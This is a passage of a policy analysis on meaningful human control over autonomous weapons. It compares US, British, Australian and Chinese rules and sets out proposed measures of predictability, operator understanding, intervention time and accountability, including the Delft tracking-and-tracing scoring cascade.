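The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The operator of a loitering munition might exercise all of that judgment before launch.

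Defenders of the policy see this flexibility as reasonable and stress the procedure. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". It calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". On this reading, officials decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon as they review it.

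Critics say the phrase can't exclude anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive, like the old one, did nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, which partly supports their criticism.

The critics are right about the phrase. The other checks are more useful, because a munition that runs past its time limit or confuses its operators fails them however "appropriate" is defined. But those checks mostly establish that the weapon does what its users want, and they would not stop a government from deciding that very little human judgment is appropriate.

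In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger commitment than the one in the directive.

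The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill tries to define the phrase. It would require supervision by operators, a way to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also write the existing review into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The targeting records would help give investigators the kind of traceability that states removed from the UN text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters evidently do not see the conditions as an obstacle to adoption. The draft could still change before it becomes law.

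### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN expert group. In 2022, China gave the same group a working paper listing the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. The table compares these three documents with the American directive.

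| Issue | United States | Britain | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with exclusions | Military AI, including AI that has nothing to do with weapons | Weapons in general, with autonomous ones as an application | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Human role | Appropriate judgment over the use of force | Clear responsibility and a defined means of control | Control at each stage from design to use | Unacceptable if no human takes part at any point |
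| Understanding | Clear interface and trained operators | Relevant people understand the system and its output | Training | Not among the listed features |
| Performance | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Demonstrated reliability and security | Testing before use | Unacceptable if the weapon learns beyond human expectations |
| Limits in use | Time and area that the commander intended | Depends on the context | Rules of engagement and targeting procedures | Unacceptable if it kills regardless of target or nobody can stop it |
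| Who judges | Three senior officials, twice | Ministry officials, with more senior approval for greater risks | Officials and commanders at their own stages | Nobody named |

JSP 936 puts five ethical principles into practice across the ministry, covering people's interests, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability. It might not apply to a munition that compares a radar signal with a stored list, because the munition may not contain anything the ministry would call AI. The munition would still need an ordinary weapons review. The American directive covers such a munition however simple its electronics are, because the directive's definition depends on who selects the target.

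Australia's approach is the closest to Roff and Moyes's idea of control before, during and after an attack. Australia's paper argues that control comes from legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures together, not from any single decision, and that commanders learn from each operation afterwards. This is a realistic description of how armed forces work, but the people responsible for one stage may wrongly assume that another stage has dealt with a risk. A reviewer might approve a munition on the assumption that the rules of engagement will keep it away from towns, while the staff who write those rules assume that the review found it safe to use there. An assessor would have to follow one weapon through every stage to find the gap.

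China's paper takes the opposite approach and lists five features of a weapon that nobody should build: enough force to kill, no human intervention in the whole process, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn that takes it beyond what people expect. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, and hardly any weapon would. The loitering munition would not meet the definition because a person chose its search area, and an abort button would also exclude it. A weapon that killed indiscriminately would also be illegal already.

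The same paper sets a much stricter standard for acceptable weapons, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time. Sensor-fuzed submunitions don't meet that standard because no one can call them off after launch, but they also don't have all five features of unacceptable weapons. China's paper therefore leaves a large group of existing weapons in neither category and doesn't specify who would decide about them.

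### Putting the conditions into contracts

A manufacturer builds what its customer specifies, so a condition in a directive has little effect until someone writes it into a contract. A buyer can easily test whether a munition ends its search within five seconds of the time set by the operator, and refuse one that fails, but a requirement that the operator "be able to exercise appropriate judgment" is hard to enforce. The Pentagon's directive asks officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI parts and for the ethical principles that apply to its AI parts.

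This does not always happen. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons. Still, the directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon, and officials have to plan for it well before then.

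Contracts can also settle who controls a weapon's software. NSPM-11 calls for clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. An army has good reason to want this, because a supplier that could switch off its weapons during a battle would be dangerous. But such a clause protects the military's control over its supplier and does not establish that an operator can stop the weapon.

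AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic sought a different kind of contract term, an assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. Anthropic's restriction would have given someone outside the government a say in which weapons went ahead. But it would have let a private company decide a question of military policy, which many supporters of tighter rules might also dislike.

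### What outsiders can find out

The United States publishes its approval rules but not its reviews of individual weapons. Human Rights Watch noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the 2012 directive. When it asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

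No approval, refusal or waiver appears to have become public, so an outsider can't tell whether the review is strict. The armed forces may have avoided proposing weapons that needed the review, or designed them to fit an exemption. Officials may also have approved or rejected several weapons without disclosing it.

Congress learns more because the Pentagon must send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 defence act added notices of any waiver and, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, extended the report to cover legal reviews. A deputy secretary who granted waivers freely would therefore have to tell the people who control his budget. These duties do not require anyone to tell the public.

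### Whether an internal review is enough

One argument for relying on such rules is that Pentagon reviewers can see test data, software and war plans that no treaty body is likely to obtain. They can tell designers to add a timer while it is still cheap, and they can stop a programme. The three officials also have somewhat different interests, since one is responsible for policy, another for technology or purchasing, and the third represents the military. This is an advantage over the UN text, which has no procedure for checking how states apply it.

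Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revised directive would help developers. It included a flowchart and a working group to advise them, and it added no major new limits. A clear route to approval may encourage the armed forces to submit for review weapons that they might otherwise have left vaguely defined, but it may also lead to more autonomous weapons.

The main objection to these rules is that everyone who signs works for the organisation that wants the weapon, and nobody outside it can check their decision against the approval file. Even an honest reviewer could accept a higher risk than the people living where the weapon would be used.

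Pressure for speed makes this worse. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, so the ordinary legal and safety reviews are the main check. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. It is sensible to avoid duplicate work, especially when drones kill soldiers while approvals are pending, but requiring an explanation only for refusals makes it easier to approve a request than to reject it. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he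 issued a corrected copy in November, so some of these terms may have changed.

The offices that do the checking are also short of resources. The GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2026 budget request would cut funding for the operational testing office by two-thirds. That office sets the standards for realistic tests, on which most of the evidence for fielding depends.

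The directive is a good checklist for an official who wants to find out whether a weapon is under control. It is much less useful to the public because the review results are unpublished, so outsiders can tell only that officials are supposed to ask the right questions. Governments have sound reasons to keep radar signatures and failure modes secret, but an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many weapons the Pentagon reviewed in a year, how many it sent back and how often it waived the review.

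Those figures would not prove much by themselves. If the Pentagon rejected no weapons, the review might be a formality, or the services might have dropped the bad designs before submitting them. Somebody would have to read the files to find out. The GAO's October report suggests that outsiders could do this without revealing secrets, since its staff got officials to admit to gaps that the department had not made public. GAO auditors could take a sample of approved weapons, check whether the evidence supported each condition, and publish only the number of weapons for which it did not.

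## How each condition could be measured

Auditors reviewing a weapon's approval file would need to know what evidence to look for and which conditions depend on others. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) deals mainly with the dependencies. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, collected what governments, organisations and researchers said about human control between 2013 and 2021. He started from Musco Eklund's categories and regrouped the proposals into five elements, arranged in the order an officer would deal with them.

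### Kwik's five elements

The framework focuses on the person who decides to use the weapon, whom Kwik calls the deployer. The table applies the framework to a loitering munition that searches a valley for enemy radars.

| Element | What it means for the munition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The officer knows how the munition works, what is in the valley and how the munition would react to it | Training, test results and surveillance |
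| Weaponeering | She chooses this weapon for the task or rejects it | Awareness |
| Context control | She sets limits on targets, area and time, and perhaps keeps a live link to an operator | Awareness |
| Predictability | She can foresee the likely strikes | Awareness and context control |
| Accountability | She can answer for the result because she knew enough and made the decision | All the others |

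Kwik treats predictability as a result of the earlier elements. The same munition is more predictable when the officer knows the valley well and confines the search to one part of it. He also accepts that one element can partly make up for another, so an officer who doesn't fully understand a system can restrict it more tightly.

The live link is the most disputed part of the framework. Kwik's sources differ on whether a person must be able to intervene during an attack, so an assessor can't use it to decide whether a munition without an abort function fails.

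Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whether it came from a government or a campaign group, so his elements include proposals that states have not agreed to. He also leaves open how much of each element the law requires, such as how much surveillance an officer needs before launch.

To measure a condition, an assessor needs something to observe and a unit to express it in. The table gives one possible measure for each of four common conditions.

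| Condition | What assessors observe | Unit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How often the weapon misidentifies objects or malfunctions | Errors per 100 trials | Field tests and simulations |
| Understanding | Whether users foresee what the weapon will do | Percentage of correct predictions | Tests based on recorded or simulated missions |
| Time to intervene | Time available compared with time needed | Seconds | Sensor and radio data, timed trials with operators |
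| Bounded parameters | False matches to expect within the limits | Number per mission | Mission settings, traffic counts and test error rates |

### Predictability

If a munition's sensor mistakes 10 out of 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets, its error rate is 1%. Testers would also have to count the real targets it misses, since a munition that never attacked anything would have an error rate of 0%.

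Showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. A munition with a true error rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes across 100 vehicles, so such a result is weak evidence that its error rate is below 1%. Testers would need about 300 vehicles without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.1%.

Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. For example, covering five types of weather, four types of terrain, six mixes of traffic and three levels of jamming would mean testing 360 combinations, or 108,000 trials with 300 vehicles for each. The ICRC notes that developers of self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to encounter enough rare situations, and that testers cannot know what share of a system's possible responses they have seen. Simulations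 are cheaper, but their designers have to know the critical situations in advance and recreate them accurately.

An average error rate can also hide a serious weakness. If testers ran 90% of their trials in dry weather, an overall error rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% in dry weather and 5.5% in rain. An officer planning an attack in the rain needs to know the 5.5% figure.

More trials under the same conditions won't reveal an error that those conditions hide. Kwik repeats a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed very good at telling enemy tanks from friendly ones but had actually learned to tell sunny pictures from overcast ones. Testing it on ten thousand more pictures taken on the same days would still have produced an excellent score.

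*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. An enemy has a reason to create such environments. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed-limit sign, and the ICRC expects armed forces to attempt such deception constantly. An error rate measured before the enemy has studied the weapon may therefore be too low.

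The ICRC's distinction between process and outcome implies that even a weapon that makes no errors can have unpredictable effects. Wood similarly argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that it is a mistake to judge autonomous weapons only by the reliability of the systems themselves. Assessors should still report the error rate, but separately for each set of conditions, and they should list any untested conditions. A reviewer could then limit approval to the tested conditions.

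### Understanding

Kwik says an officer should know how a weapon will react to its surroundings, just as an artillery officer knows how wind affects a shell. He doesn't propose a test for this, but one would be fairly easy to design. Examiners could show officers 100 situations from recorded or simulated missions, ask what the weapon would do in each, and compare their answers with what it did.

Examiners should include about as many situations where the munition attacks as situations where it doesn't. Otherwise, if the munition ignores 90 of the 100 objects it encounters, an officer who answers "ignore" every time will score 90% without understanding how the munition behaves. Examiners should also report a separate score for cases likely to surprise people, such as a civilian transmitter that resembles a military radar.

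Tests should also cover the officer who chooses the weapon and sets its limits, because in Kwik's framework she needs this knowledge most. Many tests would focus on the operator at the screen instead. Timing matters too, because the officer's score may be much lower three months after training than the day after, and a software update could make some of her correct answers wrong.

People can predict a weapon's behaviour correctly without knowing why it behaves that way, so their predictions could fail with an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. A published peer review of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* suggested that Kwik may have underestimated this "black box" problem. The test also doesn't measure knowledge of the actual valley. Assessors could measure part of that by recording how many minutes had passed since someone last observed the area, although even a recent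 observer would learn little through thick cloud.

Two proposals from 2026 include measures of understanding. One, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues), scores cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on several conditions. For understanding, a weapon gets 0 if no documents describe its behaviour before deployment, 0.5 if they specify its capabilities but do not analyse unexpected behaviour, and 1 if they describe its behaviour across the full range of intended conditions. This score is easy to check with access to the documents. But it measures what the organisation has written down, which the officer who launches the weapon may never have read.

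*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measures for military AI agents, which interpret instructions and plan their own steps. One is the largest gap between the agent's confidence in an assessment and the operator's. If a drone assigns a 90% probability to a building containing a target and its operator assigns 30%, the gap is 0.6. In the paper's invented scenario, an enemy feeds false data to eight surveillance drones, three of them accept it, and the growing gap alerts the commander. The measure would not have revealed the problem if the commander had believed the false data too.

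Sahoo also measures the time since the operator and the agent last synchronised, which they are scheduled to do every 15 minutes in the scenario. This gives a clear number, but it resets even if the operator confirms the update without reading it.

A machine can also misinterpret a person's instructions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider "control" too narrow for highly autonomous systems because it implies micromanagement. They want to adapt mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and trusts subordinates with the details. Assessors would then need to know whether the machine had interpreted its instructions correctly. Sahoo suggests comparing what operators meant with how the agent interpreted it, including when an enemy has manipulated the context. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the two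 meanings. The formula doesn't determine how far apart "watch the bridge" and "stop vehicles crossing the bridge" are, so somebody would have to decide.

### Time to intervene

If a ship detects a missile 15 km away flying towards it at 300 m/s, the missile will arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds. The crew has much less time than that to decide. The table uses invented figures for a defence system with two modes. In one mode the system waits for an operator's approval, and in the other it fires unless the operator stops it, for instance because the object is a friendly aircraft.

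| Step | Operator must approve | Operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the operator | 5 s after detection | 5 s after detection |
| Deadline | 40 s, the last useful moment to fire (missile at 3 km) | 20 s, when the system fires (missile at 9 km) |
| Delay before his order takes effect | 1 s | 1 s |
| Time available | 34 s | 14 s |

Assessors have to compare the time available with the time people need. Suppose that in trials an operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to identify the object and decide, and 2 to act. He needs 18 seconds, which he has in the first mode but not in the second. The navy could set the system to wait until the object is 6 km away, which would give him 24 seconds but leave less time for a second shot if the first missed.

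Response times vary between people, so an average is a poor guide: if the median is 18 seconds, half of the responses take longer. Testers should therefore look at the slower responses. They should time the whole sequence, because adding up the slowest time for each step would usually exaggerate the total. They should also vary the workload. An operator who needs 18 seconds for each object would take 72 seconds to deal with four in turn, and all four missiles would arrive before he finished.

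Trials can make operators look better than they are, since people who know they are being tested expect an alert. A quick button press also doesn't prove that the operator thought about the decision. Experiments on people's actual control examine this problem directly.

Stopping the machine can create new risks. The ICRC notes that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what the aircraft is doing. A crew that switches off its missile defence may be equally unprepared to defend the ship by hand. The time needed should therefore include the time to take over safely. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time before an attack begins. This would make the time available a design requirement, though it may be impossible to meet that requirement against a fast missile.

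Nayak and colleagues measure only the time available. Their score runs from 0, when an action becomes visible and irreversible at the same moment, to 1, when the operator has hours or more. The 34-second window would score close to 0 even though the operator needs only 18 seconds. A one-hour window would score much higher even if the operator needed a day to understand what was happening.

Sahoo measures whether the machine obeys by dividing the change in its behaviour by the change the operator intended. In the invented scenario, the commander tells the drones to ignore a false target, but one drone shifts only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4. An abort order to a munition is simpler to score, because the munition either breaks off in time or doesn't.

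### Bounded parameters

An assessor can check whether a munition stays within its boundary by measuring how many metres it strays, but that won't reveal whether the boundary is small enough. For that, she can estimate how many civilian vehicles the munition would mistake for targets inside it:

expected false matches = vehicles per km² × area in km² × error rate per vehicle

If false matches occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−expected number), where exp is the exponential function. The following invented example assumes 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre.

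| Area | Error rate per vehicle | Civilian vehicles | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 400 km² | 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 400 km² | 0.1% | 80 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 400 km² | 0.0625% | 80 | 0.05 | 5% |

The second area is 16 times as large as the first, so the error rate has to be one-sixteenth as high to keep the risk the same. A narrower target profile might achieve this, for example by requiring a vehicle's shape, heat and radio signal all to match. This quantifies Article 36's suggestion that weapons with broader target profiles may need tighter limits on area and time.

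With the narrower profile, the munition would probably miss more real targets, and the lower error rate is harder to prove. Testers would need to see no mistakes across about 4,800 vehicles to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.0625%, compared with 300 vehicles for a rate of 1%.

The formula assumes that vehicles are spread randomly at the same average density, that each has the same chance of causing a mistake, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that the munition examines every vehicle once and that the error rate from the tests applies in the field. Real traffic clusters on roads and at markets, and a sensor that mistakes one bus for a target may well mistake every bus of that model.

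The result can be misleading when errors occur together. Suppose false matches happen only in heavy rain, which falls on one day in ten and produces eight at once. The expected number is still 0.8 per day, but the chance of at least one is 10%, instead of 55% if the errors were independent. An officer who sees heavy rain should expect eight false matches rather than rely on these daily figures.

A longer search also raises the risk of a false match, because new vehicles arrive. If ten vehicles an hour enter the 25 km² area, a two-hour search adds 20 to the original five. The expected number of false matches rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the chance of at least one rises from 5% to 22%.

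A false match does not always lead to a wrong strike, because an operator may stop the attack or the munition may find a real radar first. The formula covers only misidentification, as do the earlier figures for the valley road.

Sahoo proposes limiting the total consequences of an agent's actions instead of the area it operates in. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent must pause for human approval when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. The surveillance drones in Sahoo's scenario have a budget of 5 each and 25 together. An armed drone with the same budget could carry out five completely irreversible actions, each scoring 1, before pausing. A commander who wanted to approve every strike would need a separate rule.

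### Why accountability resists a number

An assessor can count signed orders, complete records and finished investigations. Nayak and colleagues score a cyber weapon 0 for audit if no record of its individual actions survives, and 1 if a body outside the unit can review a full record. Such records don't ensure that anyone has to answer for what happened.

Nayak and colleagues give Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years, an audit score of 0.70, the highest of the eleven real operations. Yet they say that no international mechanism responded to it. They score operations from public information and choose the lower score when public reports lack the relevant details. Lower scores make it easier to reach their conclusion that none of the operations was under meaningful human control, although they argue that this scoring rule works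 against that conclusion.

Counting punishments would not be much better. Ten convictions might mean that courts take unlawful attacks seriously or that there were many unlawful attacks, and no convictions might mean that nobody did anything wrong or that nobody investigated.

Kwik bases accountability on knowledge and causation. An officer who understood the weapon and foresaw the danger, but still chose the weapon or failed to restrict it, knew enough to be responsible, and her decision caused the harm. He thinks accountability follows naturally when the earlier elements are in place. That works for reckless decisions but does not solve the problem Amoroso and Tamburrini raised, an unlawful strike that no one foresaw. Investigators may also struggle to find the cause. Conn (2025) notes that an error in one component of an autonomous system can set off errors in others, sometimes through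 indirect links.

A court has to decide what a particular person knew, what she should have known and whether her decision caused the harm. Averaging these findings across people makes little sense, because the full knowledge of an engineer who made no decision does not make up for the ignorance of the officer who did. Researchers on automated driving have tried to score a related condition, but for weapons an assessor would do better to record who was responsible for each decision and what that person knew.

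### Why measurement cannot set the threshold

None of these measures determines how good a result has to be. The ICRC illustrates this problem with the example of a self-driving car whose software is 94% sure that an object is a pedestrian. It asks whether the software should have to be 99.9% sure, and how anyone could be certain it had reached that level when every figure is an estimate.

In the area example, a 5% chance of a false match might seem acceptable if the munition is searching for a radar that guides missiles towards a city, but unacceptable if the radar is broken, because the military gain is smaller. The legal rule against excessive harm gives no percentage. A measurement can still make some claims hard to defend, since an officer who launched with a 55% chance of a false match could hardly say that she had not expected one.

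Setting a threshold also means choosing its unit, such as the risk per mission or the total across all missions. If an air force accepts a 5% risk of a false match per mission and flies 100 missions, it should expect about five false matches, and at least one is almost certain. People who live in the area may care more about the total than about the risk of each flight.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre distinguishes effective control, which he treats as a matter of safety and reliability, from the legal and moral questions about what makes control meaningful. Testers can help a great deal in assessing effectiveness, for example by showing that a smaller area of operation would halve the risk, or that a human crew makes more mistakes than the machine. But a government might still reasonably demand that the machine do better than people, or refuse to let it kill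 anyone however well it performs.

A formula can make the choice of a threshold look like a calculation. Nayak and colleagues set the required score for the ability to abort at 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The required score is 0.93 if R is 15 and 0.80 if R is 5. They say that their threshold is normative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. It is also unclear why that ratio should determine how dependable an abort channel has to be.

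Someone has to set a threshold before a measure can be used to pass or fail a system. Sahoo would let the procurement agency set the required score for interpreting instructions, but that agency may be under pressure to buy the system. A government could reduce the temptation to adjust the threshold by publishing it, with reasons, before the tests begin. Officials could still approve a munition that made twice as many mistakes as the threshold allowed, but they would have to explain why they had departed from it.

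## Tracking and tracing scores from automated driving

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tried to quantify responsibility, mostly in automated driving. They use a theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed for autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The theory sets two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing means that investigators can follow an outcome back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

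### How each condition can fail

The theory comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it results from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour, but the phobia stops him from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, so its behaviour has to respond to reasons too.

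A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing, as in the story of the neural network that seemed to detect tanks but was detecting the weather. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Assessors therefore need to know what a system would do if the relevant facts were different. They could test a loitering munition on pairs of scenes that are identical except for one relevant fact, such as whether there is a clinic beside the radar.

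Suppose an officer knows that her munition detects only radar signals, and accepts that she will answer for the strike. She launches it over a valley that she has good reason to think is empty, but a family parks beside the radar and the munition dives at it. Tracking fails because nothing in the munition responds to her reason for sparing the family, although tracing still holds because she understood the weapon and her responsibility.

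Tracing could fail even if the munition avoided every family. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In this example, no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

A weapon can meet both conditions and still be used unlawfully. If a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under her control according to the theory, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. An assessor who also wants to require lawful conduct has to include the laws of war among the reasons the weapon must track.

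### Control without a hand on the wheel

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. On this theory, people can also exercise control in advance, by designing a system, planning its use or choosing where it operates. For example, a road authority could give separate lanes to automated cars that handle cyclists badly. The cars' behavior would then fit the authority's reasons for protecting cyclists, even with nobody steering.

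Conversely, someone with a hand on the wheel may have little control. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite a finding that drivers need 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26.

Unlike Article 36, the theory therefore does not require a new human judgement before each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro also wants a person to make a "near-time decision" to start every attack, while Roorda, a writer on military targeting, argued that following NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not come shortly before the attack, but doubt that the procedures alone give commanders enough understanding. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon,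 who listed what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

They conclude that current systems would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Future systems might be, given better technology and training and suitable limits on their use.

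### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons are relevant. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders people and their reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses the scale to identify which people a system responds to and which it should respond to. The table illustrates this for a car and a munition.

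| Distance from the behaviour | Car | Munition |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest | Society wants safe roads and passes traffic laws | States want to protect civilians and agree on laws of war |
| Far | The driver wants to reach work on time | The commander wants to disable the enemy's air defences |
| Near | The driver wants to change lanes for an exit | The officer wants to search only one valley |
| Nearest | The driver wants to brake for a pedestrian | The operator wants to stop this strike |

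A closer reason is not always more important. A driver in a hurry may want to ignore a stop sign, but Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, hope that an automated car would stop anyway. Here the car should follow the more distant reason. The scale doesn't determine which reason should take priority, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave that to society.

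In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity that designers need to resolve before applying the theory further. "Reasons" can mean either the motives that actually move a person or the considerations that should. A commander's wish for revenge could explain an attack without justifying it, so an assessor has to decide which kind of reason a tracking score refers to.

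### From yes or no to a score out of five

Calvert and colleagues first applied the two conditions as yes-or-no questions to three crashes, two involving Teslas and one an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and, with 1.3 seconds left, calculated that it needed to brake, but its emergency braking was switched off.

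None of the three cars braked suitably, so Calvert and colleagues judged that tracking had failed. They judged that tracing had failed for the drivers because people are poor at monitoring machines, and for the designers because they knew the systems' limits but did not seem to see themselves as responsible for accidents, and many companies relied on disclaimers. The summary table allows only "yes" or "no" and has "no" for both conditions and both groups, although they concede that the systems might in some sense have tracked the drivers' reasons.

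*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) treats control as a matter of degree, "a ratio rather than in binary terms". The Delft group had already devised a table for tracing, called an evaluation cascade. It is intended mainly for policymakers and engineers, who subjectively score each person involved on four aspects, using a six-point scale. The scale presumably runs from 0 to 5, since the results are out of 5.

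The highest score that anyone receives for an aspect becomes the score for that row. If m is the highest score in a row and c is the score carried down the table, the rule is:

c<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>A</sub>

c<sub>B</sub> = min(c<sub>A</sub>, m<sub>B</sub>)

c<sub>C</sub> = min(c<sub>B</sub>, m<sub>C</sub>)

c<sub>D</sub> = min(c<sub>C</sub>, m<sub>D</sub>)

The last value, c<sub>D</sub>, is the final score. A low score in one row limits every row below it, so if nobody scores more than 2 for understanding the system, the final score can't exceed 2, even if the driver scores 5 for moral awareness.

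Santoni de Sio and colleagues report the group's scoring of a dual-mode car, which either a person or a computer can drive.

| Aspect | Score | Carried down | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 | 5 | It is fairly easy to tell whether someone or something is operating the car |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | min(5, 4) = 4 | It is also fairly easy to tell who is involved |
| C. Ability to understand and use the system | 2 | min(4, 2) = 2 | People have a limited grasp of what the system does in practice |
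| D. Understanding of one's moral responsibility | 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | People have a limited grasp of their own responsibility |

The final score is 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute the first two scores to the car's automated control system, although their rule uses the highest score of any human. Perhaps they are counting the people behind the system.

Some independent evidence supports the low score in row C. In a focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure drivers understood the driver-assistance features in their cars. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, also counted the tasks left to drivers at each level of automation. The biggest mismatch between what drivers can do and what the car requires of them was at the level where the car drives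 itself but the driver must take over when asked.

### A flaw in the cascade

The theory requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, but the table takes the highest score in each row, and those scores may belong to different people. The next table shows invented scores for a munition whose designer understands it but feels no responsibility, and whose officer feels responsible but doesn't understand it.

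| Aspect | Officer | Operator | Designer | Highest | Carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Moral responsibility | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

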